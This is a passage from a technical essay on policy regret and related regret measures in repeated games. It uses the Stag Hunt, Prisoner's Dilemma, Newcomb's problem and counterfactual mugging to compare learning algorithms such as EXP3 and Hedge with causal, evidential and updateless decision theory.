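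Tit-for-Tat does not satisfy this condition for any $\gamma$, even though it is the motivating example for RP-Regret. When two histories share no recent rounds, $L$ is 0, and the probability of cooperation after one must be at least $1-\gamma$ times the probability after the other. Tit-for-Tat cooperates with probability 1 after the learner cooperates and 0 after it defects, so it fails this requirement. An opponent who copies the learner's last move 90 per cent of the time satisfies the condition if $\gamma$ is at least 8/9.

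Zinkevich's response regret, proposed in 2005, allows strategies to depend on the entire history of play. According to Liu and colleagues, minimising it is a convex problem, but the space needed to store a strategy grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Two players with two actions each can produce more than a million possible histories in ten rounds. Liu and colleagues also relate RP-Regret to the measure Loftin and Oliehoek used in 2022 to show that no learner can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner. The two measures are the same when strategies may use unlimited memory, and regret can then grow linearly with the number of rounds.

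### Three ways to minimise RP-Regret

RP-Regret is hard to minimise because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the players' actions in each round, which makes the total loss non-convex in the learner's strategies. Liu and colleagues give three algorithms, all of which use the opponents' full strategies after each round, including what the opponents would have done after histories that did not occur. A learner playing against a person or a rival firm usually sees only the opponent's actions.

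One algorithm assumes an oracle, a subroutine that can solve the non-convex optimisation problem almost exactly, and restarts regularly to track a changing comparator. If the comparator's total change is at most $P_T$, the RP-Regret is of order $T^{0.8}P_T^{0.2}$, plus errors from the oracle and from ignoring distant history. Learning is therefore possible in principle, but the oracle may take too long to run.

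Another algorithm avoids the oracle by minimising a simpler quantity, local RP-Regret. It considers changing the learner's strategy in one round at a time, keeps the learner's other strategies as they were, and adds up the effects on the total loss. This makes the problem linear in each new strategy, so ordinary gradient descent works. If the algorithm keeps track of the last $m$ rounds, the average local regret is at most of order

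$$|\mathcal A|^{m+1}\sqrt{P_T/T}+\big((2N+1)\gamma\big)^{m+1},$$

up to smaller factors, where $N$ is the number of players and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of combinations of their actions. With two players, two actions each and $\gamma=1/8$, getting the second term below 0.01 takes $m=9$. The factor in front of the square root is then about a million.

The guarantees for both algorithms require $\gamma\le 1/8$ in two-player games, so players can reciprocate very little. If an opponent reacts only to the learner's last move, its probability of cooperating can fall at most from about 53 per cent after the learner cooperates to 47 per cent after it defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 1, defecting raises the learner's payoff by at least 0.2 in the current round, and the opponent's reaction lowers it by at most about 0.05 in the next. Constant defection is therefore the best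 response to every such opponent.

The remaining algorithm allows stronger reactions. It treats the last $M$ rounds as the state of a Markov game and optimises how often each combination of history and actions occurs, which makes the loss linear. It assumes the players remember only $M$ rounds, every action keeps some minimum probability after every history, and the opponents change their strategies slowly. An opponent who copies the learner's last move 90 per cent of the time meets these conditions. Against this opponent, constant cooperation earns 0.54 a round and constant defection earns 0.28. Reducing the average RP-Regret to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_T$ is the total change in the opponents' and comparator's strategies. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds if that total stays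 the same.

### Do learners end up cooperating?

Liu and colleagues tested local RP-Regret in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can catch a hare alone. Each player's payoffs are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Player hunts hare | 0.8 | 0.5 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare, even if they play only once. Hunting stag is riskier, since its average payoff is higher only if the other player hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time. By calculation, players who ignore history and improve their payoffs in small steps would reach the stag equilibrium from about 22 per cent of random starting points. Their average payoff would be about 0.61.

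In the experiments, both players minimised local RP-Regret by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Their strategies depended on the last one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues ran the game 10,000 times from random initial strategies, with 100,000 iterations per run. They report that minimising local RP-Regret led the players to the stag equilibrium more often.

This is evidence that learning with memory can help players coordinate, but the Stag Hunt is an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once both players hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare even if the other never reacts. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts only if players expect a response to defection.

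Liu and colleagues show that if all players have low RP-Regret under suitable conditions, repeating the resulting strategies gives an approximate subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy after any history. They do not prove that their algorithms select good equilibria, and constant mutual defection is also such an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

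Two learners can reach mutual defection even with an algorithm designed for policy regret. Suppose both use EXP3 with mini-batching in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with blocks of equal length. Each player chooses an action for a whole block without seeing the other's choice for that block, so the average payoffs over a block are the same as in a single round. Defection gives a higher payoff against either choice, so both players learn to defect.

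Each player ends up earning about 0.2 a round and has low policy regret, even when the comparison replaces its whole history of play. If one had cooperated from the start, the other would still have learned to defect, and the cooperator would have earned almost nothing. Both would earn 0.6 a round if they cooperated throughout, but policy regret compares a learner's earnings only with what it could have earned by changing its own play.

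## Does a learner that minimises policy regret take one box in Newcomb's problem?

Minimising policy regret can lead a learner to take one box, depending on how one writes down the payoffs and whether the predictor reads the learner's past actions, the policy the learner is about to use, or the learning algorithm that produces that policy. Payoffs below are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise, so the first box holds 0.001 and the second holds 1 or nothing.

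### A predictor that reads past actions

A predictor that bases its predictions on the learner's choices in earlier rounds is an ordinary adaptive adversary. If it uses only the choice from the previous round, a learner with low policy regret takes one box in nearly every round, as the earlier calculation showed.

This has little bearing on the original puzzle, because both main theories of rational choice recommend one-boxing in the repeated game. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by the payoff you should expect on learning that you had taken them. In the original problem, the box is already full or empty when you choose, so CDT recommends two-boxing, while EDT recommends one-boxing. In the repeated game, one-boxing in one round causes the box to be full in the next, so a follower of CDT who plans ahead also one-boxes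 until the last round.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, excludes repeated play from Newcomb's problem. Participants must have no motive to influence later predictions, which probably means nobody may take part twice. With a single round, there are no earlier actions to replace, so policy regret is the same as external regret.

### A predictor that reads the current policy

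Suppose instead that the predictor reads the probability $p$ with which the learner will one-box in the coming round, and fills the second box with probability $p$. The learner then draws its action independently. One-boxing pays $p$ on average and two-boxing pays $p+0.001$, so two-boxing is better whatever $p$ is. But the policy's average payoff is $0.001+0.999\,p$, as in the earlier example of a predictor that reads probabilities, and this is highest at $p=1$. Neal credits this version to Aaronson and notes that EDT recommends $p=1$ and CDT $p=0$. EDT's recommendation applies only to the choice of $p$. Once $p$ is known, the draw gives no further information about the box, so even a follower of EDT would prefer to draw two-boxing.

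If policy regret compares policies, as it does in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's Markov games, the best comparator is to always take one box ($p=1$), and the learner's policy regret is $0.999(1-p)$ per round. Its external regret, with the probability of a full box held fixed, is $0.001p$ per round. As in the game with a one-round memory, the two regrets can't both be sublinear, and a learner with low policy regret must take one box in nearly every round.

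Learners that compare actions end up two-boxing. Hedge sees after each round that two-boxing would have paid 0.001 more than one-boxing, whatever was in the box. With a learning rate of 0.01, its probability of one-boxing falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent after 100,000 rounds, and below 1 per cent after 500,000, by which point its expected payoff has fallen from about \$500,000 a round to less than \$8,000. EXP3 also ends up two-boxing, because its guarantee on external regret eventually requires it.

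The comparison here has to be between policies. Arora and colleagues' original definition compares sequences of actions, which gives a strange answer if the predictor works out EXP3's probabilities from the history of play. If the comparator is constant two-boxing, EXP3 would have recorded losses only for two-boxing, so it would lean further and further towards one-boxing. The predictor would see this and fill the box. Constant two-boxing would then appear to earn nearly 1.001 a round, although someone with a policy of always two-boxing would earn 0.001. The comparator has the same flaw as in external regret, because it plays one action while the predictor responds to another.

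Now suppose EXP3 chooses between two pure policies, "one-box for certain" and "two-box for certain", and the predictor reads whichever policy EXP3 has drawn. One-boxing then earns 1 per round and two-boxing earns 0.001, so EXP3's ordinary regret bound of $\sqrt{2Tk\ln k}$ limits it to about 167 expected rounds of two-boxing in a game of 10,000.

In Newcomb's problem, a pure policy is an action chosen in advance, so this learner has the same two options as before. But it now tosses its coin before the predictor looks.

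### Ratifiable policies

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out which policies learners that compare actions can end up with when the environment responds to their policy, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their model, the Newcomblike decision process, the reward and the next state may depend on the learner's current action probabilities as well as on the state and the action. For example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days and other drivers can't tell which days, careful driving may look best. Once other drivers know the car always drives carefully, they start cutting it off.

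This version of Newcomb's problem has smaller stakes than the usual one. The visible box holds 5. The second box holds 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, where $p$ is the probability that the learner's policy takes one box. One-boxing therefore pays $10p$ on average and two-boxing pays $5+10p$. Since the policy one-boxes with probability $p$, its average payoff is $p(10p)+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p$.

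The learners in the study are value-based. They estimate the future reward from each action in each state and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning and SARSA are common ways of updating these estimates. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, while a softmax learner gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates.

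A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action once the environment has responded to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing ($p=1$) is not ratifiable, because two-boxing would pay 15 instead of 10 against a predictor that expects one-boxing. The only ratifiable policy is always two-boxing ($p=0$). Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable. They assume that the learner eventually almost always takes an action it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. With suitable learning rates and endless exploration, Q-learning and SARSA satisfy the second assumption whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy.

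If the limit policy took an action that was worse than another given that policy, a learner with accurate estimates would eventually detect this and move away. Environments that respond continuously have at least one ratifiable policy, but it need not be good. In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy earns 5 when 10 is available.

A learner that stops exploring can converge to more policies than one that keeps exploring. Bell and colleagues show that its limit policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every pure policy satisfies this, including one-boxing. A learner that settles on one-boxing early and never tries two-boxing again can keep one-boxing, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing would have paid more.

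The theorem also allows a learner to one-box nearly all the time without its policy converging. Take an epsilon-greedy learner that values each action at its average past reward and explores very rarely. Suppose it begins by one-boxing, which earns 10. Its first experiment with two-boxing earns 15, because the predictor still expected one-boxing, so the learner deliberately switches to two-boxing. The predictor sees the change, and two-boxing now earns 5. Within a round or two, the average for two-boxing falls below that for one-boxing, and the learner switches back. Over a long game, about one deliberate round of two-boxing follows each experimental one. If experiments become ever rarer, the share of one-boxing tends to 1.

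The same learner will normally keep two-boxing if it starts that way, because two-boxing then yields 5 and its experiments with one-boxing yield almost nothing. Bell and colleagues give conditions on long-run action frequencies that allow both outcomes but rule out a steady mixture of the two. For such a learner to keep taking both actions in fixed proportions, each would have to yield the same reward when played all the time, but here one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 5. Hedge and EXP3 are therefore certain to drift to two-boxing, but not every learner that compares actions is.

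### Learners that never settle

In some environments a value-based learner can't converge to any policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in tomorrow and waits there. If Death reads the traveller's policy, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An epsilon-greedy learner always favours one city, so its policy can't converge. Softmax learners can mix equally, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action game in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture and small deviations from it tend to grow. They prove that in this game the policies of a class of learners, including softmax learners whose randomness dies away, almost surely never converge.

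The experiments use a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death pays 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, while avoiding Death pays 10. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and it earns about 6.7 on average. The experiments tested softmax learners with many schedules for reducing their randomness, running each schedule at least 20,000 times. The learners reliably found this policy if their randomness fell slowly enough, but often failed to find it if their randomness fell quickly.

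They also tried rock-paper-scissors with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, against an opponent that chooses its moves with the learner's own probabilities. In the runs they plot, softmax and epsilon-greedy learners keep shifting between actions, and the epsilon-greedy cycles grow longer. They suspect that neither type converges but have no proof, and five runs of each, however long, can't rule out later convergence.

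Work on performative prediction has found a similar gap between stable and optimal choices. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts, for example when a forecast of travel times changes the routes drivers take. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) compare the models a learner deploys with the best single model, judging each on the data its own deployment would produce. This comparison measures policy regret against an environment that responds only to the current model. A model is stable if it does at least as well as any other on the data its own deployment produces. Many training methods converge only to stable models, which are not optimal in general, so these methods don't achieve sublinear regret. If we treat $p$ as the model in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the stable choice and one-boxing is the optimal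 one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues get sublinear regret by making the learner explore how the data respond to the model. They assume that similar models produce similar data, so the data from one deployment also give a bound on how well nearby models could do. The predictor that fills the box with probability $p$ meets this assumption. If the model is a single number such as $p$, the regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

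Another way to avoid the problem is to value policies from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent of this kind with 1 dollar in the visible box and 10 dollars or nothing in the other. Their predictor has an accuracy $\alpha$ and predicts one-boxing with probability $(2\alpha-1)p+(1-\alpha)$, so a policy is worth

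$$10\big[(2\alpha-1)p+1-\alpha\big]+(1-p)$$

dollars. This rises with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and state that it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that the agent calculates correctly, and leaves open whether a learner could find the same policy by trial and error.

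### Holding an action for a block

Mini-batching, which plays each drawn action for a whole block of rounds, also works against some predictors that read the current policy. Suppose EXP3 draws an action for a block of 47 rounds. In the first round, the predictor looks before the draw and fills the box with probability $p$. In the other 46, the learner is already committed to its action, so the predictor sees a pure policy. One-boxing therefore averages at least 46/47 (about 0.979) over the block, and two-boxing averages at most 0.001 + 1/47 (about 0.022), so EXP3 learns to one-box.

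Blocks matter even more if the predictor follows Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty whenever the player chooses at random. EXP3 never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, so if it drew a new action every round, the box would always be empty. With blocks, the box is empty in the first round of each block and full in the remaining rounds of any block in which EXP3 one-boxes.

Blocks don't help if the predictor fills all 47 boxes before the draw, using EXP3's probabilities at that point. The chance of a full box is then $p$ throughout the block, and two-boxing earns 0.001 more on average. The table shows EXP3's long-run behaviour in each case.

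| What the predictor reads | New draw every round | Blocks of 47 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The previous round's action | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| The learner's probabilities for the coming round | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| The learner's probabilities before it draws for the block | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| The action or pure policy already drawn | One-boxes | One-boxes |

### A predictor that reads the learning algorithm

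Learners that choose among pure policies face the original conflict again if the predictor also reads how they choose. Suppose EXP3 is about to draw one of the two pure policies. Before the draw, the predictor reads the probability $P$ of the one-boxing policy and fills the box with that probability. The two policies now pay $P$ and $P+0.001$ on average, so EXP3 drifts towards the two-boxing policy just as it drifted towards the two-boxing action. One could add a layer in which the learner chooses among ways of mixing policies, but the predictor could read that layer too.

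This regress stops if the top layer doesn't randomise. If a learner tries each policy once in a fixed order and then keeps the better one, the predictor can foresee every choice. The learner earns 1 when it tries one-boxing and 0.001 when it tries two-boxing, so it one-boxes from then on. Randomising would prevent the learner from being rewarded for its predictability here, but a hostile adversary can exploit a learner that never randomises.

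*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a general theory of learning that covers environments that can run the learner's own program. The learner considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner must test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the learner expects, and may keep rejecting it only if the tests show that the rewards fall short of what it promised. The learner's own expectations must also not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.

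Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the learner's program, run on this very problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that could foresee its own choice and always took the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it foresaw taking, the other would pay more. A learner that meets their conditions learns to take the first option and expect 1/2, because the second pays 0 whenever the learner chooses it.

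The same conditions lead to one-boxing if the predictor runs the learner's program and so always predicts its choice correctly. The hypothesis "one-box and get 1" holds in every test, so the learner can reject it only finitely often and must come to expect at least 1. Since its expectations can't exceed its average reward, it must receive about 1 a round, which it can do only by one-boxing almost always. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 or more from two-boxing fails every test. The theory makes no use of the reward an untaken option would have given, so nothing in it corresponds to external regret.

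A person who faces a predictor of this kind may also have a causal reason to one-box. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, and that on some views of consciousness the simulation would be conscious. Participants then couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they were the simulation, their choice would determine whether the box is filled, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor relies on several unreliable simulations, randomising may be best. EXP3 only adds up the payoffs it receives, so none of this reasoning affects it.

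The predictor might also read the algorithm only once, before round 1, and fill either every box or none according to what the algorithm will mostly do. Two-boxing would then earn 0.001 more in every round, so EXP3 would learn to two-box, and an accurate predictor would leave all the boxes empty. EXP3 could not learn from the game that the predictor would have filled them for a different algorithm.

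### Environments that simulate the learner

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment run copies of the learner and base rewards on what those copies do. The copies may face situations that the learner never meets. Newcomblike decision processes are a special case, in which the hypothetical situation differs from the real one at most in the latest observation. Alexander and colleagues say that one-boxing is clearly the best strategy once Newcomb's problem is formalised in either framework. That is true if one is choosing a policy, but a two-boxer can accept the model and still say that the choice in front of the boxes is between actions.

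The Tempting Button environment has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the learner gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In the other rounds, the learner's action makes no difference. The environment checks whether a copy of the learner would have pushed a button if there had been one, and gives the learner −1 if so and 1 if not. Always pushing earns −0.5 a round on average, while never pushing earns 0.5.

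Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each:

| Algorithm | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

A learner that pushed with probability $q$ would average $0.5-q$, so tossing a coin at every button would have averaged 0, more than any of the four. Three of them came close to always pushing. Each time a button appears, pushing gives 2 more reward than not pushing, and the penalty comes in rounds where the learner's actions can't affect it. A2C and PPO adjust their policies directly instead of only estimating action values, so this weakness isn't limited to the learners covered by the ratifiability theorem.

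Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification called a reality check. The modified learner checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If not, it treats the history as unreal and repeats one fixed action from then on. In real play the check never fails, so only simulated copies behave differently. The modification clearly improved DQN and PPO in two environments that combined a pole-balancing task with rewards based on impossible histories.

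It would not help with the Tempting Button. In that problem, the simulated history changes only the latest observation and contains only actions the learner really took, so the check never fails. Newcomb's problem doesn't require an impossible history either.

### Writing the prediction into the payoffs

In most of these cases, the learner's action in a round doesn't change the chance that the box is full. One can also treat the prediction as a function of the current action and include it in the reward function $f_t$. With a perfect predictor, $f_t$ is then 1 for one-boxing and 0.001 for two-boxing, whatever happened earlier. This adversary is oblivious, so external regret and policy regret are equal, and each round of two-boxing adds 0.999 to both. EXP3 would learn to one-box without blocks or any other change.

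A full box pays 1 for one-boxing and 1.001 for two-boxing, and an empty box pays 0 and 0.001. The function takes the payoff of one-boxing from a full box and the payoff of two-boxing from an empty one, so no single content of the box could produce both. If the predictor has accuracy $R$, the function gives $R$ for one-boxing and $1.001-R$ for two-boxing, and one-boxing is better if $R$ is above 0.5005. Neal gives the same figures as the expected payoffs under EDT. CDT uses the same probability of a full box for both actions, so two-boxing always has the higher expected payoff. Choosing between these two ways of writing $f_t$ therefore amounts to choosing between EDT and CDT for a single round, and neither kind of regret determines which to choose.

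Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the evidential form in an experiment on underwater repair robots. A robot decides whether to repair an oil leak, and its payoffs, in dollars or some other unit of cost, depend on a prediction:

| | Robot repairs | Robot does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repair predicted | −2,000 | −1,000 |
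| No repair predicted | −4,000 | −3,000 |

Repairing corresponds to one-boxing. The prediction matches the robot's action with a fixed probability, even when the robot is only experimenting, so repairing has the higher average payoff if that probability is above 0.75. Meyer and colleagues ran SARSA for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. SARSA learned to repair when the probability was high and not to repair when it was low, and chose more or less at random near 0.75.

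Bell and colleagues point out that a version of Newcomb's problem with a fixed prediction accuracy for each action is an ordinary decision process, in which standard algorithms work as usual. The robot experiment therefore tests whether SARSA can find the better of two options with fixed average payoffs. The conflict between actions and policies never arises, because the prediction matches the robot's choice at the usual rate even when the robot is exploring.

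The feedback a learner receives can also determine which way of writing the payoffs it effectively follows. Suppose the predictor foresees every draw perfectly. EXP3 receives only the payoff of the action it took, which is 1 for one-boxing and 0.001 for two-boxing, so it learns to one-box. Hedge is also given the content of the box after each round. It calculates that two-boxing pays 0.001 more for the same content, so it learns to two-box and earns about a thousandth of what EXP3 does, despite having more information.

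*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a short proof that a learner which chooses whatever has worked well in the past follows EDT, and EXP3's behaviour here fits that result. If we hold the content of each box fixed, EXP3's external regret grows by nearly 0.001 a round. This doesn't contradict EXP3's guarantee, which assumes that the adversary fixes the payoffs of both actions without knowing which one EXP3 draws.

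## Is minimising policy regret the same as choosing updatelessly?

Minimising policy regret and choosing updatelessly often lead to the same behaviour, but they are different. Before observing anything, an updateless agent adopts the plan that looks best, and it keeps to that plan. Policy regret measures how far a learner fell short of a set of alternatives, and guarantees about it mean little unless the game has many rounds. No published paper appears to equate the two ideas, so this comparison is an inference from their definitions.

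### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) in a common form. An agent takes an action $a$ and gets an outcome $e$, which also depends on a hidden state $s$, such as the content of the second box in Newcomb's problem. Both theories choose the action with the highest expected utility, but they calculate the probability of an outcome differently:

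$$\text{CDT: }\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)\qquad\qquad \text{EDT: }\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

Only EDT treats the action as evidence about the hidden state.

Followers of both theories also take into account what they have observed, which leads to trouble in the problem posed by *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for \$100. On heads, it gives you \$10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again. Paying now costs \$100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth $0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100$, or \$4,950.

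If the coin lands tails, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. The LessWrong forum's page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. A follower of EDT would commit to paying at any time before learning how the coin landed. A follower of CDT would commit only before Omega examined them to make its prediction, because a later commitment could not affect the prediction.

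Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this conflict between earlier and later preferences. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's post. Dai treats the agent as a program $S$ that takes all its memories and observations as an input $X$ and returns an output. The world is another program, which may run $S$ in several places. The agent chooses its output by considering the consequences in all the worlds it cares about, weighted by their original probabilities. After seeing tails, it still counts the worlds where the coin landed heads, so it pays.

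Dai's original version chose an output for one input at a time. LessWrong gives an example of what can go wrong. Someone shows the agent a coin toss and offers it \$10 or \$20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently after the opposite toss. The agent may take the \$10 because it expects that it would have done so in the other case too. In 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent choose the whole map from inputs to outputs at once, which gets it the \$20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. The agent calculates

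$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

for every map $f$, where $U(E)$ is the utility of a possible course of events $E$, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of $E$ if the agent uses $f$. It finds the best map $f^*$ without looking at its input, and then returns $f^*(X)$.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, the agent sees balls drawn one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and predicts the colour of each. The best map gives red a probability of 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating after each draw, but the updateless agent decides in advance how to respond to each possible sequence of draws.

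### What the two ideas have in common

Policy regret evaluates a comparator together with the adversary's response to it, and $EU(f)$ evaluates a map together with the world's response to it. Neither evaluates one course of action using the environment's reaction to another.

This protects both from an objection that Oesterheld and colleagues make to ordinary regret. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability $p$ earns an average of

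$$\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}{4}.$$

The reward rises from 1/4 at $p=0$ to 3/4 at $p=1$, yet minimising ordinary regret requires $p=0$, which gives the lowest reward. If policy regret compares values of $p$, the best comparator is $p=1$, which is also the updateless choice.

The version of policy regret closest to updatelessness is Nguyen-Tang and Arora's for Markov games, where the opponent responds to the learner's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches. Yudkowsky similarly writes in *Updateless decision theories* that, in the problems UDT treats as fair, the payoff may depend on what the agent would do given any observation, not only the one it receives. In the original definition of policy regret, losses depend only on the actions the learner takes.

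### Tossing the coin every round

The following repeated version of counterfactual mugging is invented. A fair coin lands heads or tails in each round. On tails, the predictor asks the learner for \$100. On heads, it gives the learner \$10,000 if the learner paid the last time the coin landed tails. Until the first tails, every heads brings \$10,000. The learner chooses between "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". The average results over 1,000 rounds are:

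| | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | \$4,950,000 | \$50,000 | \$0 |
| Always refuse | \$10,000 | \$0 | \$4,940,000 |

Always paying earns an average of \$4,950 a round, the same as the expected value, before the toss, of paying in Nesov's problem. Its external regret is \$50 a round, because external regret assumes the predictor would have kept rewarding the learner even if it had refused to pay the \$100 due in half the rounds. Policy regret takes into account that the predictor stops rewarding a learner that refuses. One refusal saves \$100 but forfeits \$10,000 for each heads before the next tails. There is one such heads on average, so each refusal loses an average of \$9,900.

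The predictor has no fixed memory length, since the last tails may be any number of rounds ago. But the chance that it was more than $m$ rounds ago is $2^{-m}$, which is below 0.1 per cent for $m=10$, so mini-batching works well. With blocks of 47 rounds, the previous block affects only about one round of the current one on average. Paying earns an average of at least \$4,737 a round over a block and refusing at most \$213, so EXP3 learns to pay, whereas without blocks it learns to refuse.

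Paying in this game does not require updateless choice. Each payment causes later rewards, so a follower of CDT who plans ahead also pays. LessWrong's page on counterfactual mugging suggests that CDT recommends paying when the problem recurs. The page also distinguishes cases where an updateless policy benefits the agent in its actual situation from cases where it benefits a different possible self. A learner that always pays in the repeated game loses money overall only if fewer than about 1 per cent of the tosses land heads, whereas someone who pays on tails in Nesov's problem is certain to lose \$100.

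### A single toss

Regret guarantees don't help in the one-shot problem, because a bound that grows more slowly than $T$ is uninformative when $T=1$, and the agent has no earlier round in which to learn how Omega behaves.

One can still calculate the policy regret of each policy, assuming that Omega reads the policy before the toss. Refusing is better by \$100 if the coin lands tails, and paying is better by \$10,000 if it lands heads. Arora and colleagues' adversary fixes in advance everything except the learner's actions, so heads and tails count as two different adversaries, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover both. An updateless agent averages over the two outcomes instead. The table also includes the worst payoff, which a very cautious agent might care about most.

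| | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff with a fair coin | \$4,950 | \$0 | Pay |
| Largest policy regret | \$100 | \$10,000 | Pay |
| Worst payoff | −\$100 | \$0 | Refuse |

An updateless agent and an agent that minimises its worst-case policy regret both pay here, as they would for any coin whose chance of heads is above about 1 per cent. If that chance is only 1 in 1,000, paying loses \$89.90 on average, so an updateless agent refuses. The chance of heads doesn't affect the largest policy regret of either policy, so an agent that minimises it still pays.

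Averaging policy regret over heads and tails would give the updateless answer again. The best comparator's payoff for each side of the coin does not depend on what the agent does, so the policy with the lowest average regret always has the highest average payoff. But that calculation needs a probability for the coin, which the agent has to get from its prior.

### The best policy in hindsight

Even without a prior, policy regret can differ from updateless choice because it uses the best comparator in hindsight. Chris Leong and a forum member called cousin_it independently proposed a symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging, described on LessWrong. Omega asks for \$100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays \$10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays gets \$9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing.

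If the coin lands heads, the map "refuse on heads, pay on tails" earns \$10,000, so someone who always pays has a policy regret of \$100 against it. If the coin lands tails, the same map loses \$100. Its average payoff is \$4,950, and an updateless agent rejects it in favour of always paying. No one can know in advance which of the two maps that pay on only one side will turn out best.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret because they think it captures the ordinary meaning of "regret" better than the standard definition does. Policy regret is a way to score algorithms, and very different algorithms can score well. UDT is a rule for choosing a plan, and it applies whether or not anyone scores the results.

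The original comparators are also more limited than the options an updateless agent considers, because they include only constant actions. In another invented game, the learner sees a coin toss each round and answers A or B. It earns \$10 if its answer differs from the last one it gave for the other side of the coin. Always giving the same answer earns nothing, so a learner that earns nothing has no policy regret against constant actions. But answering A on heads and B on tails earns about \$10 a round. An updateless agent that knew the rules would choose this policy or its reverse.

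Policy regret can include maps from observations to actions as comparators, but with just two actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million such maps. If mini-batched EXP3 treated each map as a separate action, its regret bound against an adversary with a memory of one round would exceed $T$ until the game had lasted about 800 million rounds. An updateless agent avoids this search by calculating what each map would earn, which it can do only if its prior already describes the game.

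### When the prior is wrong

In long games, a learner with low policy regret does nearly as well on average as an updateless agent limited to the same comparators. Suppose the learner's policy regret is at most $R(T)$ against every adversary in some class. Against each adversary, it earns at most $R(T)$ less than the best comparator for that adversary. For any prior over the class, its expected reward is therefore at most $R(T)$ below that of any single comparator, including the one with the highest expected reward, which the updateless agent would choose. If $R(T)$ is sublinear, any shortfall per round tends to zero as $T$ grows.

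An updateless agent that can choose learning algorithms does at least as well as this learner on average under its prior, because the learner's algorithm is one of its options. But it can do badly if its prior is wrong. In the repeated Newcomb game, suppose a contrarian predictor fills the box after the agent two-boxes and leaves it empty after the agent one-boxes. An updateless agent that was certain of facing the usual predictor might one-box for all 1,000 rounds. It would earn \$1 million in round 1, when the box is full, and nothing after that.

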